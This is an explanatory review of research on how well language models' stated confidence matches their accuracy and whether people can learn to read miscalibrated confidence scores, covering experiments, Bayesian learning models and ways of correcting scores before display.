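Someone who uses several AI systems mixes their curves in the same way. If the less accurate system states higher confidence, high scores will seem less reliable even if each system's curve rises. The table shows Lee's results for models given the three texts with no information about their origin. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

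| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% |

A user who switched between Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 would find the lower confidence scores far more trustworthy. Sánchez's chart-reading test found a smaller difference in the same direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 84%, while Claude Fable 5 had an average confidence of 89% and an accuracy of 97%. But GPT-5.6 Sol was as confident as Gemini and as accurate as Claude, so high confidence isn't a reliable sign of a weak model.

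Other evidence shows that weaker models overestimate themselves more, but this doesn't mean that accuracy falls as confidence rises. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) found this greater overestimation among six models answering questions about 37 programming languages. If two models both state 90% confidence and one is right 50% of the time and the other 80%, the weaker one is more overconfident even though its stated confidence is no higher.

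Among the five small models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested, the weaker ones did not consistently state higher confidence. Since all five were heavily overconfident, adding each model's ECE to its accuracy gives a rough estimate of its average stated confidence. Mistral 7B was more accurate than Gemma 3 4B (28% against 16%) and also stated higher confidence (about 98% against 94%), while Llama 3.2 3B was right 23% of the time and stated about 85%.

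Models differ greatly in how high their confidence scores tend to be. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, the choice of model predicted confidence far better than anything else the researchers measured, and the odds of a higher rating varied 40-fold between models. A user who assumes that a score of 90 means the same in a new system as it did in a previous one may therefore be badly wrong.

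An update can change the curve too, even if the new model uses its scores in the same way. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) considers two models that give the same spread of scores to their right answers and the same spread to their wrong answers, but differ in overall accuracy. If a is the overall accuracy and v is the accuracy at score c, it follows from Bayes' rule that

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = \log\frac{a}{1-a} + \log\frac{P(c \mid \text{right})}{P(c \mid \text{wrong})}$$

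The update changes only the first term on the right, so accuracy rises by the same amount in log-odds at every score. If overall accuracy goes from 60% to 80%, a score that used to mean 50% accuracy now means 73%, and one that used to mean 80% now means 91%. In Li and Steyvers's formula, the user would only have to raise b, their general level of trust.

Real updates can also change the scores. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, two OpenAI models about two years apart, average confidence in Lee's test fell from 86% to 64% while accuracy rose from 25% to 63%. Someone who had learned to distrust GPT-4o's scores in the 80s would be wrong to distrust GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the 60s even more. If they didn't know the model had changed, they might conclude from using both that answers with lower scores are more often right.

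## Can people learn an AI system's curve from experience?

People can learn within 50 answers that an AI system's confidence scores are too high or too low, if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Even then, many fail to learn a reversed curve. There is much less evidence that people can learn curves as shallow as those of real systems. In several experiments where the scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well, participants took them more or less at face value.

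### Fifty answers from four systems

The most direct test is the dot-counting experiment by Li and Steyvers, in which people had only an AI system's score to tell them whether its answer was right. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned 200 people to one of four systems, about 50 to each. Every system was right half the time, so always accepting or always rejecting its answers would do no better than guessing. Participants earned a cent for each correct judgment and typically finished in about nine minutes.

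Li and Steyvers generated the scores on the log-odds scale. For each system, they drew the scores of right answers from one bell curve and the scores of wrong answers from another, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the standard condition, the curves were centered at 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, which correspond to scores of 73% and 27%. Li and Steyvers moved both centers up by 1 for the overconfident system and down by 1 for the underconfident one, and they swapped the centers for the reversed one.

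The table shows how often participants judged correctly in their first and last ten trials. The "face value" column, calculated from these settings, shows how often someone would judge correctly if they accepted answers scored above 50, rejected those below 50 and guessed at 50.

| System | Typical score, right answers | Typical score, wrong answers | Face value | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
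| Standard | 73 | 27 | 97% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88 | 50 | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50 | 12 | 75% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27 | 73 | 3% | 42% | 69% |

In the standard condition, participants didn't need to correct the scores. They would have been right 97% of the time from the start if they had taken the scores at face value, but they began at 62%. They may have relied partly on their impression of which color they had seen most of, and that impression couldn't help them. Much of the improvement in this condition must come from learning to use the scores at all, and the same is probably true in the other conditions.

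Participants in the overconfident condition did correct for some of the system's overconfidence. They ended at 87%, well above the 75% they could have reached by taking the scores at face value. The share of the system's wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% at first to 19% by the end, while someone who kept taking the scores at face value would still have accepted half.

The reversed system was the hardest to learn. Participants' acceptance of its wrong answers fell from 68% to 35%, and their acceptance of its right answers rose from 51% to 73%. But 44% of participants were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, and Li and Steyvers count them as non-learners. In each of the other conditions, fewer than 15% were non-learners. The true share for the reversed system may be slightly higher than 44%, because a person who guesses has about a 13% chance of scoring above 60%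 by luck.

### What changes after each answer

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with their straight line in log-odds, in which b is the person's general level of trust and w is how strongly that trust responds to the score. After each answer, the person compares the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with v, the accuracy they expected at the score c. Both numbers then change in proportion to the error:

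$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g - v)$$

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates α_b and α_w set the size of each change. Each can differ between right and wrong answers, so the model has four learning rates for each person, plus the starting values of b and w.

On average, participants started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so they expected an answer scored 50 to be right about 65% of the time. Suppose someone with these beliefs sees the overconfident system make a mistake at a score of 70. They expected 77% accuracy, so the error is −0.77. With the learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimated for this condition (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w after a wrong answer), b falls to 0.25 and w to 0.66. The person now expects 69% accuracy at a score of 70. Their expected accuracy at 90 also falls, from 89% to 84%, although they have seen no new answers with that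 score.

In Busemeyer and colleagues' associative network, by contrast, a mistake mainly affects trust at nearby scores. Changing trust at every score makes learning fast when a straight line fits the system's curve.

An answer scored 50 changes only b, because the log-odds of 50% is zero. With the overconfident system, participants seemed to adjust w much faster after right answers (0.55) than after wrong ones (0.05), which Li and Steyvers interpret as strategic. The scores may explain part of this difference. Wrong answers in that condition had scores centered on 50, where w hardly affects the person's judgment, so the experiment gives little information about how fast w would change after a mistake.

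By the last trial, b had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9 for the overconfident system and risen from 0.57 to 2.5 for the underconfident one. For both of these systems and the standard one, w had risen from around 0.5 to between 2.7 and 2.9. The model's predictions matched participants' choices on 75% of trials.

In the reversed condition, both learners and non-learners at first expected higher scores to mean higher accuracy. The learners' average w fell to −2.15, while the non-learners' fell only to 0.01. So the non-learners had stopped trusting high scores more than low ones, but hadn't learned to trust low scores more. This fits the idea that people drop the rising rule before they try a falling one, which the older experiments with negative cues also suggest.

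According to the model, learners changed w more than three times as fast as non-learners after a right answer (0.14 against 0.04) and more than thirty times as fast after a wrong answer (0.50 against 0.015). The two groups adjusted b at similar rates. This places the difference between the groups in w but doesn't explain it. Li and Steyvers estimated the learning rates from the same choices they used to sort people into groups, so people who learned the reversal were almost certain to have higher rates for w.

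### Nearly a step

The settings of the experiment also determine the calibration curves that participants had to learn. Let x be the log-odds of a score, and let μ_right and μ_wrong be the centers of the two bell curves. Right and wrong answers were equally common, so the log-odds of an answer being right is the logarithm of the ratio between the heights of the two bell curves at x:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right} \mid x)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid x)} = \frac{\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}}{\sigma^2}\left(x - \frac{\mu_{\text{right}} + \mu_{\text{wrong}}}{2}\right)$$

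With centers 2 units apart and a standard deviation σ of 0.5, the slope is 2 / 0.25 = 8, so the log-odds of being right rise by 8 for every one-unit rise in the score's log-odds. A perfectly calibrated system has a slope of 1, and an overconfident classifier that needs a temperature of 2 has a slope of 0.5.

The next table compares the overconfident system with that classifier. The last column shows the accuracy participants expected by the end, taking b as −1.9 and w as 2.8.

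| Score | Overconfident system in the experiment | Classifier with a temperature of 2 | Participants' expectation after 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03% | 50% | 13% |
| 60 | 1% | 55% | 32% |
| 70 | 23% | 60% | 62% |
| 80 | 96% | 67% | 88% |
| 90 | 99.99% | 75% | 99% |

The curve in the experiment is nearly a step. An answer scored 60 was almost certainly wrong, and an answer scored 80 was almost certainly right. Even with scores rounded to the nearest 10%, as they were on the display, accuracy was still about 1% at 60, 26% at 70 and 95% at 80. Scores of 70, the only ones that left much doubt, came up on about one trial in 16. A participant who simply accepted answers scored 80 or more and rejected the rest would get about 97% of the judgments right.

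The condition labels can also mislead. The "overconfident" system was overconfident on average, with a mean score close to 70% and an accuracy of 50%. But it was underconfident at scores above about 76%. For example, answers it scored at 80% were right 96% of the time. The standard system's curve was also far from the diagonal, since its answers were right 96% of the time at a score of 60% and 4% of the time at a score of 40%.

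Li and Steyvers conclude that people can compensate for miscalibration as long as the curve is monotonic, but their results support a narrower claim: people can find a new cutoff when a score predicts the outcome almost perfectly. The scores in their experiment had an AUROC above 0.99, while the language-model scores described earlier mostly had AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.8. In log-odds, the experiment's scores had a cue validity of 0.89, higher than that of the strongest cue in Naylor and Clark's experiment.

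Li and Steyvers also tested overconfidence by moving the whole curve to the right and leaving it very steep. Temperature scaling corrects a different kind of overconfidence, in which the curve is shallow and the difference between two scores is larger than the difference in accuracy. No participant had to learn a shallow curve, because every rising curve in the experiment was much steeper than the diagonal.

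A classifier with a temperature of 2 also gives its user much weaker evidence. Its accuracy rises by 12 points between scores of 60 and 80, compared with 95 points for the system in the experiment. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a user would need to check about 270 answers at each score to detect the 12-point difference, while a handful would be enough for the experiment's system.

The learning rates from the experiment would be too high for such a classifier. If a user already had the right expectations, one mistake at a score of 80 would lower b by about 0.31, while the accuracies at 60 and 80 differ by only 0.49 in log-odds. The user's trust would rise and fall with the latest few answers and never settle near the curve. People might adjust more slowly when outcomes are this noisy, but the experiment didn't test this.

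In one respect, the classifier's curve should be easier to learn. Participants started with an average w of 0.69, which isn't far from 0.5, so a user with average beliefs would mainly have to lower b from 0.6 to 0. But they would see few signs that they needed to, and doing so might not change their decisions. When the classifier chooses between two labels, its accuracy is never below 50%, so someone who has to call each answer right or wrong should always call it right. Learning the curve would help only a user who needs more than 50% certainty, such as one who checks every answer with less than a 70% chance of being right.

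The failures in the reversed condition carry over to real systems better than the successes do, because the reversed curve was steep (a slope of −8) and participants got immediate feedback on every answer. If 44% of people can't learn a reversal that is almost perfectly reliable, even more would probably fail to learn a gentle one, such as the falling example near the start (a slope of about −0.3).

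### Weaker signals

Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, tested whether people could correct for a constant bias of about 15 points, and found no sign that they did. Their 60 participants watched two fictional advisers, whom they believed to be real people, guess which of two pictures showed a certain alien. Each adviser gave an answer and a confidence, and the participants then saw the correct answer. After 120 such trials, the participants made 60 bets without seeing the pictures, relying only on the advisers' conflicting answers.

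One adviser was well calibrated and the other was either underconfident or overconfident, but both were right equally often. A participant who had learned the advisers' curves would have followed the underconfident adviser unless the calibrated one was more confident by over 15 points. Participants instead generally followed whichever adviser was more confident, with a slight preference for the calibrated one when the two were about equally confident. Those who saw an overconfident adviser varied widely, but on average they also took the stated confidence at face value.

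In a control task where both advisers were equally confident but one was more accurate, participants favored the more accurate adviser by about the right amount, so they had been paying attention. They seem to have learned which adviser was right more often but not what each adviser's confidence meant. This is surprising because every 30 trials they also saw a summary of each adviser's accuracy and average confidence.

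This experiment differed from Li and Steyvers's in several ways that could explain the contrast. Its participants only watched during the learning phase, so they never made a judgment that turned out to be wrong. They had to keep track of two advisers, whose confidence appeared as a position on a slider with no numbers. The relation between confidence and accuracy was also gradual, as it is in most real systems. The experiment can't show which difference mattered most.

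People may also notice miscalibration without acting on it. Stanciu and Fiser describe an experiment by Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) in which participants' ratings of an adviser's credibility reflected the adviser's calibration, but calibration had no detectable effect on how far participants changed their own estimates after hearing the advice. Each adviser in that experiment was always right or always wrong, though, so participants had little reason to pay attention to confidence on individual trials.

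Long practice with a real classifier doesn't guarantee that people will discount misleading scores. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people sort 192 noisy photographs into 16 categories. They answered once alone and once after seeing a classifier's advice, then learned the right category. Some saw only the classifier's top choice, while others also saw its confidence in every category as shades of green.

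Showing people the classifier's confidence raised their odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate of three classifiers. With the least accurate, it lowered those odds by 23% and made people more likely to change their first answer. The least accurate classifier also had the largest calibration error, so its confidence scores may have misled people. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy. They also compared averages over the whole session, which may hide improvement toward the end.

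Users usually have their own opinions, unlike the participants in Li and Steyvers's task, who could not usefully form any. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Are You Really Sure?* that people make more errors in relying on AI advice when their confidence in their own judgment is miscalibrated.

People often report no change in their trust after seeing whether an AI was right. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed 7,200 trials in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each outcome, participants estimated how likely the AI was to be correct in the future. In 67% of cases, the estimate did not change.

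Some of this stability is reasonable. Suppose someone believes an AI is right 80% of the time and gives this belief as much weight as ten observed answers. By Bayes' rule, a right answer should raise their estimate only to 82%, while a wrong one should lower it to 73%. Someone who reports round numbers would therefore report no change after most right answers. Biswas and colleagues likewise found that people were more likely to change their estimates when the outcome was further from what they expected.

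Averaged over all trials, participants changed their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule required. When they did change an estimate, they changed it by about the right amount. Biswas and colleagues warn that this second result doesn't prove that people learn almost perfectly when they learn, because it excludes every case in which the estimate stayed the same. The participants were also estimating only the AI's overall accuracy on a task, which is easier than learning a calibration curve.

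### Telling users about the miscalibration

Without help, most people don't notice that an AI system is miscalibrated. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), participants identified which of three American cities a photograph showed, then saw an AI's answer and confidence score and decided whether to change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time, but its average score was 60, 70 or 80, depending on the group. Participants did ten practice tasks, said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, overconfident or well calibrated, and then did 30 more tasks without feedback.

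In one experiment, 126 people practiced without learning which answers were right. In another, the researchers told 126 people during practice whether the AI was miscalibrated and in which direction, gave them feedback after each task, and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end. The table shows how many people recognized the miscalibration and how much the AI's advice improved their accuracy in the later tasks.

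| AI's average score | Recognized it, no help | Recognized it, with help | Accuracy gain, no help | Accuracy gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (underconfident) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70 (well calibrated) | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80 (overconfident) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The people without help could compare the AI's answers only with their own guesses, so their failure to notice the miscalibration is weak evidence about whether people can learn from outcomes. But feedback on ten tasks wouldn't have helped them much, because a perfectly calibrated AI with an average score of 80 would still get seven or fewer of ten answers right about a third of the time. The people who had help probably recognized the miscalibration because the researchers told them about it.

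Recognizing the AI's overconfidence hardly improved people's decisions. People who knew about it followed the AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more of its right advice. They adopted its suggestions 46% of the time, compared with 70% among people without help and 59% among those who knew their AI was well calibrated. They also trusted its answers less than people without help did, although the answers were just as accurate.

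Li and colleagues suggest that people see overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill, so both reduce trust in the answers as well as in the scores. The example in the warning may also have contributed. It described an AI that is 90% confident and right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was 10. People who took the example literally would have discounted the scores twice as much as they should have.

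A warning that gives the size of the error might therefore work better. For a system that is 10 points overconfident, users would need to hear that an answer scored 80 is right about 70% of the time, and that the answers are no worse than before. Li and colleagues didn't test such a message. They also gave all three kinds of help together, so their results can't show how much each one contributed.

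Nobody told the participants in Li and Steyvers's reversed condition about the reversal. Telling them that high scores meant wrong answers might have helped many of the 44% who failed, since students in the older experiments could use a negative rule immediately after thorough instructions.

### Showing results on similar cases

A system can show how often it was right on similar cases instead of a confidence score. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other kinds of information in an experiment with 272 people. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, education and working hours. They did 10 practice tasks and 40 scored ones, and learned after each whether their decision was right.

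An AI that was right 80% of the time advised four of the five groups of participants. To find similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to predict which cases the AI would get wrong. Each branch ended in a set of similar people, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about that set.

| Information shown | Average accuracy |
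|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. Knowing the overall accuracy made people follow the AI more often, but they couldn't tell from it which answers to doubt.

The AI made eight mistakes in the 40 scored tasks. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the additional information, either a confidence score or accuracy on similar cases, was suitably low for half of the mistakes and misleadingly high for the other half. Compared with seeing only the answer, seeing a low confidence score cut the odds that people would follow a mistake by 39%, while seeing a misleadingly high one multiplied those odds by 2.8. Accuracy on similar cases cut the odds by 45% when it was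 low and multiplied them by 1.9 when it was misleadingly high.

Showing accuracy on similar cases may therefore be slightly safer than showing a confidence score, but the differences between these two groups were not statistically significant. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article on the same experiment, describes the information about similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original figures don't support this well, since people who had that information followed the AI's confident mistakes more often than people who saw only its answer.

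Another advantage of results on similar cases is that users don't have to work out what the number means, because it is already a measured accuracy. But they must rely on the developer's choice of which cases count as similar. The decision tree in this experiment predicted the AI's mistakes with only 66% accuracy, on data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

### Correcting the scores before display

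A developer can also spare users from having to learn the curve by replacing each score with the accuracy measured at that score. This works for a curve of any shape. If a system is right 45% of the time at a score of 90 and 65% of the time at 70, the display would show 45 and 65. The corrected scores lie on the diagonal, so users can read each one as the chance that the answer is right. A developer can measure the curve on thousands of answers, while a user may check only a few dozen. The correction can put the scores in the right order, but it can't otherwise improve discrimination, and it may fail when the data change.

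The experiments by Li, Yang and colleagues give the best evidence that well-calibrated scores help more than warnings do. The three AI systems they tested gave equally accurate advice, but people improved by about 12 points with the one whose average score matched its accuracy and by only 7 or 8 with the two miscalibrated ones, even when they had help.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference, but the result mainly shows how strongly people follow confidence labels. In the experiment, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 20 points when the confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points when it was "miscalibrated". Advice counted as calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated system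 is sometimes wrong with high confidence, so no correction could turn all the miscalibrated cases into calibrated ones.

Accurate scores may not always lead to the best decisions. Fregosi and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) in which people sometimes made better decisions when an AI's stated confidence was higher than its accuracy justified. If people give a score too little weight, exaggerating it can compensate. But the right amount of exaggeration would depend on the user, and exaggerated scores would mislead someone who had learned to read the original ones.

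Correcting the scores can also make them less useful for teaching people to judge their own certainty. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in pictures were cancerous. They practiced with feedback, then with predictions from a classifier that was 94% accurate, and then took a test without help. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the predicted category.

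Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. At the start, all three groups were about as overconfident as a classifier that needs a temperature of 3.5. The group that saw the cautious probabilities ended at about 1.8, while the other two hardly changed. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts.

The participants who improved seem mainly to have copied the classifier's caution. Their own accuracy was around 70%, and the cautious scores suited it better than the corrected scores did. A hospital might therefore want to show trainees more cautious scores than it shows doctors who are deciding whether to accept the system's answer. But trainees who later used the corrected system would have to relearn what a score of 80 meant.
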